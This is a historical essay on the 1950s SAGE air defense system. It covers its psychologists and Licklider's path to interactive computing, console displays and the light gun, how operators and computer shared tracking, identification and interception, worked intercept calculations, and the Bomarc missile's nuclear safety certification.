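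Some of the psychologists published on visual search. Bloomfield, in a later study of how people find targets, cites experiments by Green and Anderson from 1956 and by McGill from 1960. The experimenters had few cards to show, presumably too few to test anyone repeatedly without the person learning them, so they pooled the results of many untrained observers. Bloomfield points out that pooled data can show roughly what a variable does but hide some effects. This matters for air defense because an operator would sit at the same kind of screen for months. The experiments are also weak evidence about SAGE because Bloomfield's citation does not connect them with work on its displays, and McGill's appeared two years after the first direction center opened.

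In its early years the group worked mostly on the radar picture and how people could detect information in it. It collaborated with electrical engineers on sending data and with engineers from the Polaroid Corporation on analog graphics, but had almost no direct connection with the laboratory's digital computers. So the laboratory's display specialists were working on a different kind of display for part of the time when Forrester's programmers were deciding what an operator at a Whirlwind screen should see and do.

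Licklider's own publications from these years are mainly about hearing. His best-known project with a military use was auditory radar, in which an operator listens to a radar echo as well as looking at it. The spinning blades of an engine make the echo flutter, and a receiver can turn the flutter into a sound. For example, 40 blades turning 100 times a second produce a tone of 4,000 cycles a second, close to the top note of a piano. He worked on this with Harry Shector, a statistician at the Air Force's Cambridge research center, and the engineer William Huggins, and the military flew them around to try it.

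The listeners could tell one type of aircraft from another, and Licklider said they could count the blades in a jet engine. Auditory radar might therefore have helped to identify aircraft, but it would not have settled whether an aircraft was friendly, because the listeners could not distinguish between two engines of the same type. The military was most excited about the chance to hear at once that an engine was failing. The idea had come up during the war and been dropped, and after this revival people largely forgot about it again.

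### A test of angled consoles

The clearest link between the psychologists and SAGE's equipment is a small experiment from the spring of 1954. The track monitors, who corrected the computer's tracking, had to compare information on two display consoles. Bert Green, a psychologist in the laboratory's Group 38, tested whether setting the consoles at an angle to each other helped. According to Lincoln Laboratory's *Biweekly Report for May 21, 1954* (1954), he found very little difference between the two arrangements when eight Air Force personnel cross-referred from one console to the other. All eight preferred the angled arrangement, so Division 6 decided to angle the monitors' consoles in the AN/FSQ-7 by about 30 degrees.

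The preference was probably real. If the eight had chosen at random, the chance of all of them picking the same arrangement would have been 2 × (1/2)⁸, or one in 128. The performance finding is less certain, because a test on eight people can easily miss a modest difference. The engineers' reasoning was still sensible because angling the consoles did no measurable harm and the people who would sit at them liked it.

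However, the psychologists may not have thought of the angle. According to the report, the consoles already stood at about 30 degrees in the XD-1, the prototype of the AN/FSQ-7. Green's test therefore gave Division 6 a reason to keep an existing feature. Somebody in his group could have suggested it earlier, but the report has no information about who did. Group 38 isn't identified there as the psychology group either, although Green's profession and the subject of his test make that likely.

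Division 6 made other decisions about the operators' equipment. Lincoln Laboratory's *Biweekly Report for January 1, 1954* (1954) announced that John Newitt would represent the division on the layout of the XD-1's consoles and that comments on the layout should go to him. Another engineer, Corderman, remained responsible for the electronic design.

The May report shows programmers doing much of what would now be called interface design:

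- J. Levenson and W. Attridge chose the equipment, the displays and the possible actions for the person who would evaluate tracking in the 1954 Cape Cod System.
- The section that directed weapons specified its own indicator lights, light guns and displays.
- The data-screening section rearranged the floor plan of the AN/FSQ-7's operations area. It moved corridors and shrank the combat center, which gave the air surveillance room about 40 percent more space. The section used the space to add a few consoles that it had overlooked and to give operators more room.
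- Someone proposed showing operators the boundaries of the areas where masks blocked the radar data. The engineers planned to try this with one radar in July to find out how useful it was.

Any of these people could have talked to the psychologists, and the test of angled consoles suggests that they sometimes did. But the light gun came from Everett's work on Whirlwind, and the programmers decided what most stations displayed. The 30-degree angle is the only console feature with a documented connection to a psychologist at the laboratory, and he tested it after it was in the prototype.

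Licklider helped found Lincoln Laboratory's psychology group and then became a consultant to it. The group advised the engineers, who made the decisions. On this evidence, the description "head of SAGE's human-factors team" is wrong about both his post and the group's authority. The largest psychological experiments on air defense crews took place at the RAND Corporation in California.

### From analog models to the TX-2

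Licklider's interest in digital computers came at least as much from his research on hearing as from air defense. In 1951 he published a theory of how people perceive pitch. It used autocorrelation, a way of finding the rhythm in a signal by comparing the signal with a delayed copy of itself. If *x*(*t*) is the sound pressure at time *t* and τ is the delay, then

autocorrelation at τ = average of *x*(*t*) × *x*(*t* − τ)

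When τ equals the time the sound takes to repeat, the peaks of the copy line up with the peaks of the original, and the average is large. A sound made of tones at 400, 600 and 800 cycles a second repeats every 5 thousandths of a second. Its autocorrelation therefore has a peak at that delay, which corresponds to a pitch of 200 cycles a second, even though the sound contains no tone at that frequency. Listeners tend to hear the missing pitch. Fano credits Licklider with the clever observation that the nervous system could roughly carry out the three required operations, which are delay, multiplication and averaging.

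Licklider filled a laboratory with analog computers to build models of the brain. These computers represent each quantity in a model by a voltage. He took over equipment that others at MIT had discarded as faulty, since he needed less precision than they did. His two full-time technicians had to get used to building without blueprints and not finishing anything too well, because he would want to change it the next day. One machine solved its equations 30 times a second and displayed the answer, so he could turn a knob and watch the model respond. But an analog computer's wiring limits the kinds of model it can represent, and he eventually concluded that he could not do what he wanted with such machines.

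An experiment on speech had already led Licklider to digital computers. At Harvard he had found that people could understand speech surprisingly well after he reduced its waveform to two levels, one for positive and one for negative. The reduced signal kept the times when the wave crossed zero and little else. He now wanted to make such signals artificially, with one binary digit for each moment, lasting at least a second and preferably five or ten.

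Licklider could have stored the digits in flip-flops, circuits with two vacuum tubes that each hold one digit, but they cost about $25 apiece. If the timing is accurate to a ten-thousandth of a second, one second of sound takes 10,000 digits, or $250,000 worth of flip-flops. Whirlwind's memory of 256 sixteen-digit words in 1951 would have held less than half a second of sound, and its later memory of about 2,000 words could hold around three seconds. Licklider could not afford the circuits, so he would "sneak into" computers that other people were building and program them. He thought this was probably how he first got to use one.

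People in Cambridge also talked a great deal about computing. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), held weekly meetings of 40 or 50 people. Licklider attended faithfully. When he found the mathematics hard, his colleague Walter Rosenblith would explain it in the car on the way home. Licklider also visited the Harvard laboratory of the computer pioneer Howard Aiken.

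Fano describes Whirlwind as Licklider's first close encounter with a powerful digital computer, and stresses that it had a screen and a light gun and responded at once. Licklider certainly knew the machine, but his own account gives the computers at Lincoln a smaller role. He said that he got his hands on them only "a little bit," not for hours, and that their main effect was to convince him that he had to have one.

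Licklider's most direct encouragement came from Wesley Clark, an engineer who designed experimental computers at Lincoln Laboratory. Clark had learned on Whirlwind to work at a computer directly, watching its display and changing the program as he went. He designed the TX-0, a small machine with transistors instead of vacuum tubes, and its much more powerful successor, the TX-2, to be used this way. Licklider remembered that Clark got hold of him one day, gave him a lecture about digital computing, and suggested that he spend a couple of hours every day at the TX-2. Clark remembered simply demonstrating the machine and its displays and leaving Licklider to draw his own conclusions.

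Licklider may have misremembered which machine it was. He dated the invitation to before he left MIT in 1957, but the TX-2 was not in full operation until 1958, so he cannot have used it for long while he was still at MIT. Clark may have shown him the TX-0 first, or an unfinished TX-2. Both computers had a screen and a light pen, so he would probably have learned much the same about working with a display from either one.

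The invitation made Licklider choose between learning digital computing properly and trying to build a psychology department, because he saw that he could not do both. At about the same time, Harvard offered Miller a professorship, and the MIT section began to break up. In 1957 Licklider wrote a proposal called "The Truly SAGE System." That year he also left for Bolt Beranek and Newman, an acoustics firm in Cambridge whose founders he knew from MIT. He agreed to start a hearing research laboratory there, and the firm agreed to buy him a digital computer.

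## How operators and computer exchanged information at the console

By 1957, SAGE's engineers had decided what operators would see on their screens and how they would respond. *Sage*, a paper published that year by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, describes a floor of the direction center divided into rooms for air surveillance, identification, weapons control and other jobs, with up to 50 operators in one room. Most operators sat at consoles connected directly to the AN/FSQ-7 computer.

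IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959) describes a typical console as having a large round screen in the middle, a small one at the upper right, a set of switches, and warning lights and alarms. Many consoles also had a light gun and a telephone. Everett and his colleagues were writing before the first center opened, so they had no experience of regular service to draw on. But an experimental sector at Lexington, Massachusetts, built around the XD-1 prototype, had been complete since 1955, and people there were already testing the equipment and its operating procedures.

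### The two screens

The situation display, a large 19-inch screen, showed a map of all or part of the sector, with tracks, radar returns, boundaries and predicted interception points. It served the same purpose as the old plexiglass map, but each operator had a separate copy and could change what it showed.

The computer used a magnetic drum to store a coded table of everything to be displayed. Separate equipment read the table and redrew the map on the screens every two and a half seconds. When an aircraft moved, the computer only had to rewrite that aircraft's entry. In one cycle the equipment could draw about 200 types of display, using up to 20,000 characters, 18,000 points and 5,000 lines.

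An item could reach an operator's screen in four ways:

- It was always there.
- The operator switched it on.
- The operator asked the computer to prepare it.
- The computer forced it onto the screen because it had very high priority.

Forced displays showed operators problems they did not know to ask about. Levenson's 1953 program for Whirlwind had already alerted a track monitor when the computer was losing an aircraft, and SAGE's designers made such alerts a standard feature. But programmers had to decide in advance which events justified interrupting an operator, a decision that a teller in a manual direction center could make on the spot.

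The small screen, called the digital display, was 4 inches across according to Everett and colleagues and 5 according to IBM. It showed tables of letters and numbers, such as the weather at several airbases, that would have crowded the map or changed too slowly to need constant redrawing. If the computer rejected an operator's action, this screen showed the reason.

David Casteel was an Air Force officer who ran a maintenance crew on the SAGE computer in Oregon from 1962. His 2004 messages in *Recollections of the SAGE System*, written from memory, describe how this screen worked. An electron beam passed through a letter-shaped hole in a metal plate and left a charge of the same shape on a fine mesh behind the screen. A second, weaker beam then lit the screen through the charged places. The message stayed until the computer erased it, and if left too long on an unused console, it burned a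 mark into the screen.

The equipment could send a total of 10,000 characters to all the digital displays every few seconds. Casteel remembered about 100 consoles in a center. If each had a digital display, that is about 100 characters per console, or a line or two of print, which is enough to explain a rejected action but not much more.

### Switches and the light gun

Each console could hold between 25 and 100 bits, or binary digits, of keyboard input for the computer at one time. Even 25 bits are enough for a useful instruction. Ten bits can identify one of 1,024 tracks, and another five can specify one of 32 actions for that track.

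Typing in a position would have been more awkward. On a map 400 miles wide, marked off in quarter miles, each coordinate takes 11 bits, so both would nearly fill the smallest keyboard. The operator would also have had to read them off the map first. The light gun made this unnecessary because the computer already had the coordinates of everything it displayed. The engineers had brought the gun over from Whirlwind, and it worked on the same principle, with a small red circle projected onto the screen to help the operator aim. Casteel recalled that after the operator pulled the trigger, the next flash from a suitable spot opened an electronic gate, and the drum entry for that spot, including its coordinates, passed into memory reserved for that gun. The program then read the console's switches to determine which action the operator wanted.

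The light gun responded only to the newest radar returns and to the dots that marked the positions of tracks. The equipment drew both more brightly than the rest of the display. An operator therefore could not select a coastline by accident. Operators also could not select old returns, although one of Whirlwind's programmers had once proposed that they do so.

Casteel remembered that the display drew the returns from seven scans in order, oldest first, so that an aircraft appeared as a crawling trail of dots. If the radar turned once every 12 seconds, the trail covered 72 seconds, in which an aircraft at 480 knots would fly 9.6 nautical miles. The operator could judge from the whole trail whether it was an aircraft, then fire the gun at the dot at its head to start a track. Operators also used the gun to give aircraft identification numbers, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE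 Defense*.

Operators could make requests of the computer, reply to its requests, and have it transfer a message to someone else's console. Some information arrived by voice telephone or teletype, and staff punched it onto cards for the computer to read. Other conversations were never entered into the computer. Operators passed on the computer's results by telephone and radio when an automatic link was unnecessary, too expensive or not feasible.

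### A hundred to one

The computer could generate over 100,000 bits a second for the displays. All the keyboards together held a little over 4,000 bits, which the computer read "every several seconds." If it read them every four seconds, the keyboards could supply

4,000 ÷ 4 = 1,000 bits a second

and the ratio of display to keyboard capacity was about 100 to 1. Reading them every two seconds would make it 50 to 1, and every eight seconds 200 to 1.

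These figures are capacities, not measurements of use, and they include much repetition. The equipment redrew an unchanged coastline 24 times a minute. Each keyboard bit recorded whether a switch was on or off, so the computer kept reading the same bits while an operator sat watching. The keyboard figure excludes the light gun, punched cards and telephone conversations.

The ratio for a single operator could have been higher still. Casteel recalled that the equipment sent all the map data to every console in parallel, and that the console then blocked whatever the operator had not selected. Someone who switched on several crowded categories could therefore receive far more than an even share of the 100,000 bits, which would be 1,000 bits a second for each of 100 consoles. Each keyboard sent about 10 bits a second.

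Most of what operators entered was a choice among things the computer had already displayed, and a choice takes few bits. Two are enough to mark a track as friendly, unknown or hostile. The small amount of information they sent therefore doesn't mean that they did only a hundredth of the work. The Valley committee had wanted to keep judgement for people and mechanize nearly everything else. Under such a plan, one would expect a great deal of information to go to the operator and very little to come back.

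### What each operator could know

Engineers were working on ways to filter the display before SAGE had its own computer. *Increased Facilities for Visual Display in the WWI Input-Output System* (Young, 1954) described many new switches for choosing which parts of Whirlwind's output to show, and a new mechanism for making the choice at each screen.

Everett and colleagues stressed that the computer tailored each display to the operator's job, while Casteel stressed that operators decided for themselves what to look at. Both seem to be right, because the designers decided which categories existed, which switches a console had and which items would appear regardless of the operator's choices, and the operator chose within those limits. The Computer History Museum's description of a console that showed all the activity in its assigned airspace is therefore too simple.

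An operator identifying aircraft could work from the tracks and leave out the radar returns behind them. This made the map cleaner but removed the evidence that a track was real. In 1950, controllers trusted tracks from other stations so little that they waited to see the intruder on their own scopes. The situation display could show tracks and radar returns on the same map, so a direction center operator whose console offered both could check a track against the returns without waiting.

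The computer at the control center, one level above the direction centers, was the AN/FSQ-8. It was nearly the same machine as theirs, but it received no raw radar data. Control center displays combined what the direction centers had sent. If nobody in a direction center had started a track on an aircraft, the officers supervising the whole division could not see it on their screens.

Everyone in the old room looked at the same plexiglass map, so an officer could assume that the person beside him had seen the same mark. SAGE's separate displays also took away this unplanned benefit. Two people could discuss a track over the telephone when only one of them had it on the screen.

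### Delays

An operator's action took effect only when the program processed it. The program ran its routines in a fixed rotation, each at least once a minute and many every few seconds. Bragar (1955) recorded in *SAGE System Meeting* that the engineers had just agreed on solutions to the technical problems of displays and manual inputs but were still studying the "frame time," apparently the length of this rotation. Casteel remembered it as about 15 seconds, divided into three five-second parts.

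His figures allow a rough estimate of the wait after an operator pulls the trigger, excluding computing time. The equipment takes up to 2.5 seconds to redraw the spot, a routine that runs in every part of the rotation may not run for up to 5 seconds, and the result takes up to another 2.5 seconds to appear. The total wait is therefore at most 10 seconds and averages 5, which agrees with the "several seconds" that Everett and colleagues gave for displaying requested information. For a routine that runs only once per rotation, the wait averages 10 seconds and can reach 20, in which time an aircraft at 480 knots flies 2.7 nautical miles.

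SAGE handled delays in radar data much better than the manual system, where a mark on the board could be one to three minutes old and the crew could not tell how old it was. SAGE's input equipment stored a time with each radar message because the computer might not process it for several seconds. A program could use that time to correct the position for its age.

The delay was no shorter when traffic was light, because the program finished early and waited for the clock before starting its next round. The designers preferred this because a regular schedule simplified input and output, and they thought it did not reduce performance. Presumably it also let operators learn how long a reply should take.

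Some effects took much longer. Everett and colleagues acknowledged that several minutes might pass before new data had its full effect throughout the system. They did not say which functions would be this slow, but a three-minute delay would be as long as the worst delays in the old plotting rooms.

### Glare, clutter and mistakes

During the Second World War, radar crews had worked in darkness or near darkness because light falling on a screen washes out faint spots. A direction center needed enough light for people to move around and read paper. The foreword to a volume on the problem by the Armed Forces-NRC Committee on Vision listed several recent solutions, including one called broad-band blue. The usual idea behind colored lighting was to light the room in a color that a filter over the screen would block while letting the screen's glow through.

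SAGE's lighting was enough of a problem that the volume includes a separate paper on it, by R. T. Mitchell, according to the National Academies Press contents list. One of the console rooms was nicknamed the "Blue Room," according to an article on SAGE's bunkers in The War Zone, a defense news site. Casteel wrote that the digital display's contrast was not very great, but that people could read it in the low light.

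Operators could reduce clutter on the map by switching categories off. To remove radar clutter, SAGE used a version of the mask that the Cape Cod engineers had placed between radar and computer. Each return made a blue flash on a special screen, followed by a long yellow glow. A light sensor above the screen responded only to the blue. An operator could paint over a hill on the screen with a liquid that blocked blue light. This removed the hill from the computer's data, but he could still see its yellow glow through the paint and might notice an aircraft crossing it. At the Oregon radar station where Casteel had worked earlier, crews kept much of the screen's central area painted over until a better radar arrived.

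Neither Everett and colleagues nor IBM reported how well operators read these screens after several hours, or how often they fired the light gun at the wrong dot. Casteel, who repaired the consoles but did not fight air battles on them, thought they were remarkably successful. Unlike the console operators, his crew could monitor the computer by ear. A loudspeaker connected to one bit of the arithmetic unit made a rhythmic rustling as the program ran, and a sudden change in the sound usually meant a serious fault.

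The rejection messages could help only with human errors that a program can recognize. In September 1952, three of Whirlwind's interceptions had failed because someone entered the wrong airspeed for the fighter. A program can easily reject an airspeed of 4,000 knots. But 300 knots is plausible, so if someone enters it for a fighter flying at 400, the program has to compare the entry with the fighter's radar track to detect the error.

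## Who did what between detection and interception

Before SAGE entered service in 1958, its engineers had to put in writing what the computer would do and what each operator would do. Lincoln Laboratory's *Biweekly Report for 29 July 1955* (1955) shows this work in progress. An engineer drafted an operational specification for each job in the direction center, discussed it with officers of the Air Defense Command, which would run the centers, and revised it for their formal agreement.

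In July 1955 the engineers had a plan for identifying aircraft and a first draft on directing interceptions, but they had written nothing on track monitoring. According to Lundberg's (1955) *Summary of Lincoln Laboratory Technical Information Releases Pertaining to the SAGE System*, by the end of the year the laboratory had formally released specifications for starting tracks, entering data by hand, using weather reports, grouping aircraft into raids and running the command post. The summary did not yet list specifications for identification, height finding, weapons assignment or directing interceptions.

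Suppose an aircraft is flying north off the coast at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, and nobody at the direction center knows about it.

### Starting the track and keeping it

Both the computer and the operators looked for new aircraft. *Automatic Tracking System Transfer Function* (Bleier and Vassalotti, 1957) described the arrangement about eighteen months before the first center opened. The program paired radar returns that were a plausible distance apart and opened a tentative track. It promoted the track to "established" if later returns fitted and deleted it if they didn't.

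The program could initiate tracks only in the parts of the map that the Initiation Supervisor set aside for it, using a device called the area discriminator. Five Track Initiators covered the rest by eye. Presumably the supervisor gave the initiators the areas with hills and storms, where the Cape Cod program had produced many false tracks. Whether a person or the computer picked up an aircraft would then depend mainly on where it was flying.

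Operators could also speed up the program's decisions or reverse them. A Track Initiator who was sure of an aircraft could change a tentative track to established without waiting for more returns. An operator at the Tracking Officer's position could start a track as established or remove a track from the system. The program itself deleted any tentative track within two miles of an established one, probably to avoid following the same aircraft twice.

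Once the track was established, the computer maintained it automatically as long as returns appeared close to the predicted positions. If a return appeared farther out, the program treated it as a possible turn and waited for a full 15-second round of its routines, called a frame, before deciding. It also graded the quality of its tracking and marked the track as lost after a run of poor grades. If it detected trouble it could not resolve, it called in a track monitor, who made the kind of corrections Levenson had worked out on Whirlwind.

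A crew could also cut off a bad source of data. A SAGE veteran recalls in *Return to SAGE* that people could always intervene, even if they had to shut something down. When a newly installed radar produced ghost tracks, the staff switched it off and turned the old one back on.

### Height and identity

A small number of height-finder radars measured the altitude of selected aircraft, one at a time. If each measurement takes 20 seconds, for example, a height finder needs 20 minutes to measure 60 aircraft, and an aircraft can fly 160 miles in that time. Someone therefore had to decide which aircraft to measure first. The engineers who specified weapons assignment also specified height finding, so the weapons staff probably had priority in using the height finders. The program recorded how old each altitude was, which mattered because the aircraft might have climbed or dived since the measurement.

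Meanwhile the center tried to find out whose aircraft it was. IBM's manual lists three main methods:

- An aircraft with Mark X equipment, a transponder, identified itself automatically.
- An aircraft approaching the coast had to use a prearranged corridor, give check words and fly check maneuvers.
- Military and commercial flights had to file flight plans. Staff entered these into the computer, and the program compared them continuously with the radar data. It counted how often an aircraft strayed from its planned course and alerted operators each time.

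A mismatch with a flight plan was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. An airliner flying at 300 knots that took off ten minutes late would be 50 nautical miles behind its planned position. Someone had to check for ordinary explanations, perhaps by telephoning the airport.

The program tried to label each new track as friendly and, if it failed, labelled the track "pending." Bleier and Vassalotti mention no other identity that it could give an aircraft from outside, and operators in the Identification Section decided which tracks were hostile. Leaving that decision to operators protected airliners from a fault in the program. It helped less against a bomber whose crew had copied an airliner's route or a transponder's signal, since the program might label the bomber friendly before anyone had looked at it. The designers seem to have anticipated this, because the program had a special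 marking for "suspicious friendlies" and updated it on the screens every frame.

The aircraft off the coast has no transponder or flight plan and isn't in a corridor, so the program leaves it pending. The identification operators can't account for it either. As in the manual system, the crew can presumably send up a fighter so that its pilot can identify the aircraft by sight.

### Committing a weapon

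An Air Force film, *In Your Defense*, shows what was supposed to happen next. Earnest, Wong and Edwards (1998), two SAGE veterans and a historian, showed it during their public talk, *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes*. The film is publicity, and the battle in it goes perfectly, but it is useful for the job titles and the order of events.

Once the identification operators have declared the track hostile, an alarm sounds in the weapons direction section. The Senior Director and the Senior Weapons Director assess the threat from the displays. The track then goes to a Weapons Director, who decides to send fighters and assigns an Intercept Director to control them until they attack. Codes on the screen show that the tracking is good and which Weapons Director and Intercept Director are in charge, so anyone with the track on their screen can see whom to call about it.

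These officers made the decisions that Valley's committee had reserved for people in 1950, including whether to attack and what to send. The computer gave them much of the information they needed. It kept the status of the air bases and their weapons up to date and counted the weapons already committed. It also counted tracks that still had no weapon assigned, in a class labelled "HUK," presumably for hostile and unknown aircraft, and raised an alarm if their number passed a set limit.

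The control center ranked above the direction center's officers and, according to IBM, allocated weapons to the sectors, ordered the state of alert and set the overall status of each sector's weapons. A Weapons Director could therefore choose only among weapons that the control center had left in the sector. Inside the direction center, the Senior Director probably had authority over the surveillance and identification staff as well as the weapons staff. Keesler Technical Training Center's *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), an Air Force textbook, gives the Senior Director that responsibility in the smaller centers that later backed up SAGE, where the Senior Director served under the Battle Commander.

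Sending up a fighter could force the computer to drop another track. Each fighter needed a place in the computer's table of tracks, which had a fixed size. If the table was full, the program made room by deleting tentative tracks or by marking others for removal about 15 seconds later. The tracks it could mark were friendly aircraft, "fakers" (aircraft playing the enemy in an exercise) and pending tracks. The program raised an alarm when it marked a track, but although the designers had operators choose the targets, they did not require an operator's approval for these removals. In a crowded sky, the computer could therefore drop an aircraft that nobody had identified yet in order to follow a fighter on its way to a different one.

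The directors could also give the target to the Army, whose Nike missiles defended small areas around cities and other important sites. SAGE supplied the target's position, and the Army's command post and batteries carried out the attack.

### Working out the interception

Suppose the Weapons Director picks a fighter already in the air, 60 miles east of the bomber. The fighter flies 10 miles a minute and the bomber flies 8. The computer has to calculate the collision course.

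The fighter has to keep level with the bomber, so it must fly 8 miles north each minute. Let *A* be the angle between its heading and north. Then

10 × cos *A* = 8, so *A* ≈ 37°

Compass headings run clockwise from north, so 37 degrees west of north is a heading of 323 degrees. What remains of the fighter's speed takes it west toward the bomber:

10 × sin *A* = 6 miles a minute

time to meet = 60 ÷ 6 = 10 minutes

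In that time the bomber flies 80 miles north and the fighter flies 100 miles. Until they meet, the fighter stays due east of the bomber while the distance between them shrinks. If the fighter starts to drift ahead of the bomber or behind it, the Intercept Director can tell that the heading is no longer right.

A late decision lets the bomber get much farther before it is intercepted, because the fighter is only a little faster. If the directors take one more minute to commit the fighter while it circles in place, the bomber is 8 miles farther north when the chase begins. The chase then takes 12 minutes instead of 10, and the two meet 104 miles north of the bomber's starting point, 24 miles farther than they would have without the delay.

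Now suppose that the fighter leaves on time, but the bomber turns 30 degrees to the left after five minutes. The fighter is then 30 miles to its east. The program has to do the following:

1. It recognizes the turn. In the first 15 seconds the bomber moves only about a mile away from where the program expected it, so a single return could easily be an error.
2. It estimates the bomber's new velocity, which is now 6.9 miles a minute north and 4 miles a minute west.
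3. It calculates a new heading for the fighter. To keep level, the fighter must also fly 6.9 miles north each minute, which takes a heading of 314 degrees and leaves 7.2 miles a minute to the west.
4. It calculates a new time and place. The gap closes at only 3.2 miles a minute, so the fighter needs another 9.3 minutes instead of 5. The meeting point is now 105 miles north and 37 miles west of where the bomber started.

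A modest turn by the bomber has nearly doubled the time remaining. If the fighter has to return to where it started, its round trip also grows from 200 miles to about 286, and it may no longer have the fuel. The program can recalculate the intercept every time the bomber turns, but a Weapons Director may prefer to call the fighter back and send one from a base farther west.

The program kept correcting the fighter's heading as new radar data came in, so its first calculation did not have to be perfect. Les Earnest, an engineer in the Lincoln Laboratory group that worked out the guidance, recalled that early versions ignored the fighter's turning radius. A fighter at 600 knots banked at 45 degrees has a turning radius of about five miles and needs some 50 seconds for a right-angle turn, during which the bomber flies six or seven miles. According to Earnest, the early program still brought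 the fighter onto roughly the right course. But to attack from the side, the fighter had to reach a certain point and then turn toward the bomber. A later version did this better because it allowed for the turn.

### Voice, data link and the way home

At first an Intercept Director read the computer's orders to the pilot by voice radio, giving the direction, speed and altitude to fly. The data link, a digital radio channel, later let the computer send these orders to a small display in the cockpit, and the director supervised them instead of reading them out. The director could still correct an order by voice radio, and the pilot could still object to one.

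Sending orders by data link instead of by voice also removed a person who might notice an absurd number. Earnest recalled that one contractor built the link's transmitter and another its receiver. They had agreed on how many bits each item should have, but not on which end to send first. If a heading takes nine bits, 314 degrees is 100111010. Read backward, that is 010111001, or 185 degrees, which would send the fighter almost due south. An Intercept Director reading the order aloud, or a pilot who knew roughly where the bomber was, might well have questioned it. The contractors had to redesign one of the two systems.

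SAGE used command tracking only for fighters that the program was not matching to radar returns. This method worked only while the pilot followed the computer's orders. If the fighter flew 10 degrees off the ordered heading for a minute, the track on the screen would be 1.7 miles from the real aircraft.

The computer only had to bring the fighter close to the bomber, a stage the manual calls midcourse guidance. In the film, the fighters then lock on to the target and fire their rockets. Afterward the computer calculates the way back to base. In the first example, the return trip from the meeting point is 100 miles on a heading of 143 degrees.

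| Step | Computer | People | Who could overrule or decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Paired returns and opened tentative tracks in permitted areas | Five Track Initiators started tracks elsewhere | Initiation Supervisor set the areas; Tracking Officer could drop a track |
| Track monitoring | Followed the aircraft, graded the tracking and called for help | Track monitors repaired tracks in trouble | Tracking Officer |
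| Height finding | Kept each altitude and its age | Height-finder crews measured selected aircraft | Probably the weapons staff |
| Flight-plan matching | Compared plans with tracks and reported deviations | Staff entered the plans | Identification operators |
| Identification | Labelled tracks friendly or pending | Identification operators decided which tracks were hostile | Probably the Senior Director |
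| Threat evaluation | Displayed and counted tracks and weapons | Senior Director and Senior Weapons Director judged the threat | Control center |
| Weapons assignment | Showed which weapons were available | Weapons Director chose the weapon | Senior officers in the center; control center allocated weapons |
| Guidance | Calculated heading, speed and altitude; sent them by data link | Intercept Director supervised or spoke to the pilot, who attacked | Intercept Director, by voice |
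| Return to base | Calculated directions home | Pilot flew them | Probably the Intercept Director |

### Why these jobs stayed with people

Everett and colleagues wrote that SAGE used operators because some tasks were "better performed by the man." Their examples were passing on the computer's results by telephone or radio, recognizing some patterns faster and more meaningfully than the computers of the day could, and, most important, making tactical judgements such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons.

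The claim about patterns is the most convincing, since the early 1957 program still started from two returns, while a Track Initiator could judge a whole trail. Everett and his colleagues limited the claim to "our present computers," so they did not assume the advantage was permanent.

Relaying messages is a poor example of work that people do better than machines, because the tellers who did it were among the weakest parts of the old system. SAGE kept people in this job only where an automatic link was impractical or not worth its cost. A data link took over relaying messages to the cockpit as soon as engineers could make it work.

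Some jobs existed because the engineers had tried to automate them and had not fully succeeded. Eighteen months after Boehmer and Wieser reported the failings of automatic initiation, there were still five Track Initiators and a supervisor who could block automatic initiation in whole areas. Track monitors were needed for a similar reason. Bleier and Vassalotti wrote that with some radar data the program could not keep following an aircraft and had to signal the monitors for help. The designers also said that people were better at these jobs, which is an equally fair explanation. Still, each improvement in the program would leave the initiators and monitors with less to do, but would not reduce the Weapons Director's work in the same way.

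SAGE left the decision to commit weapons to people because the Air Force needed an officer to be responsible for it. At the 1998 talk, Earnest said that SAGE could not launch a weapon without human intervention. A Weapons Director always had to designate the target, and an Intercept Director had to launch against it. Edwards added that the designers had considered automatic launching. The computer already had the target's track, the state of the weapons and the guidance calculations, so it was probably close to being able to send the launch command itself.

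Identification belongs in more than one of these groups. The program did the routine work of checking transponders and flight plans. People handled the cases it could not settle, partly because they could make inquiries and partly because declaring an aircraft hostile was close to ordering an attack on it.

Operators could overrule many of the program's results but had much more difficulty changing its rules. The program ran many functions automatically or semi-automatically, and crews could adjust this with switches, according to the SAGE Programming Agency (1970), the Air Force unit that was then taking over the program from its contractor. Anything the switches did not cover needed new instructions. The agency acknowledged that some changes in tactics or weapons would require so much programming that they might have to wait or take another form. Programmers at a direction center could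 make an emergency fix to their own copy, but they could not change the master tape, and new versions typically came out many months apart, as Earnest and colleagues recalled. For example, a Tracking Officer who disagreed with the program about one aircraft could act at once, but an officer who wanted pending tracks never to give up their places to fighters would have had to ask for a new version.

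### Bomarc

Bomarc, an unpiloted missile that could carry a nuclear warhead, left the least for people to do. It took off vertically with the help of a rocket, accelerated until a ramjet could take over, and flew toward the target at high altitude. On command, its radar searched below for the bomber, and the missile dived to attack. Earnest, whose group connected Bomarc to SAGE, said this was how it worked in theory.

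The Bomarc missile could not take orders by voice. In the later backup system, according to Keesler Technical Training Center, fighters normally used the data link but could switch to voice, while Bomarc always used the data link. Guiding the missile was much the same problem as guiding a fighter, but there was less time to correct mistakes and no pilot to consult. If a missile flies 25 miles a minute and starts 60 miles east of the same northbound bomber, it needs a heading of 289 degrees and reaches the bomber after about two and a half minutes, only 20 miles north of the bomber's starting position. The program completes about ten frames in that time. An Intercept Director who notices something wrong halfway through has 75 seconds left to correct it.

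People contributed mainly before the launch. Inside the direction center, the Weapons Director designated the target and passed it to an Intercept Director, who launched the missile. Much higher authorities decided separately whether nuclear warheads could be used at all.

Earnest led the team that had to certify Bomarc for its nuclear warhead. They had to prove that no combination of failures was at all likely to launch a missile by accident, and they had to consider ways a missile could receive a command that nobody had sent. They also had to prove that one person acting alone could not deliberately launch one. In Earnest's words, it had to take "at least two berserk people."

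An earlier review had found a dangerous fault. Crews could set a missile site to "test" and send it practice firing commands to check the electronics. The missiles stored those commands, so if someone then turned the switch back to "operate" without resetting every missile individually, the missiles would all rise and fire. Boeing, which built Bomarc, quickly fixed this.

The certification team found another fault, this time in the two telephone lines that ran from the computer to each launch site. A box at the far end switched to the second line if the first failed. If both failed, the box amplified the noise on the line and turned it into a stream of random bits. One of Earnest's engineers calculated that a valid firing command would turn up by chance in a little over two minutes. This is plausible for a short command. At the 1,300 bits a second SAGE used on its other telephone lines, two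 minutes of noise contains 156,000 bits, and a particular pattern of 17 bits turns up about once in every 131,000.

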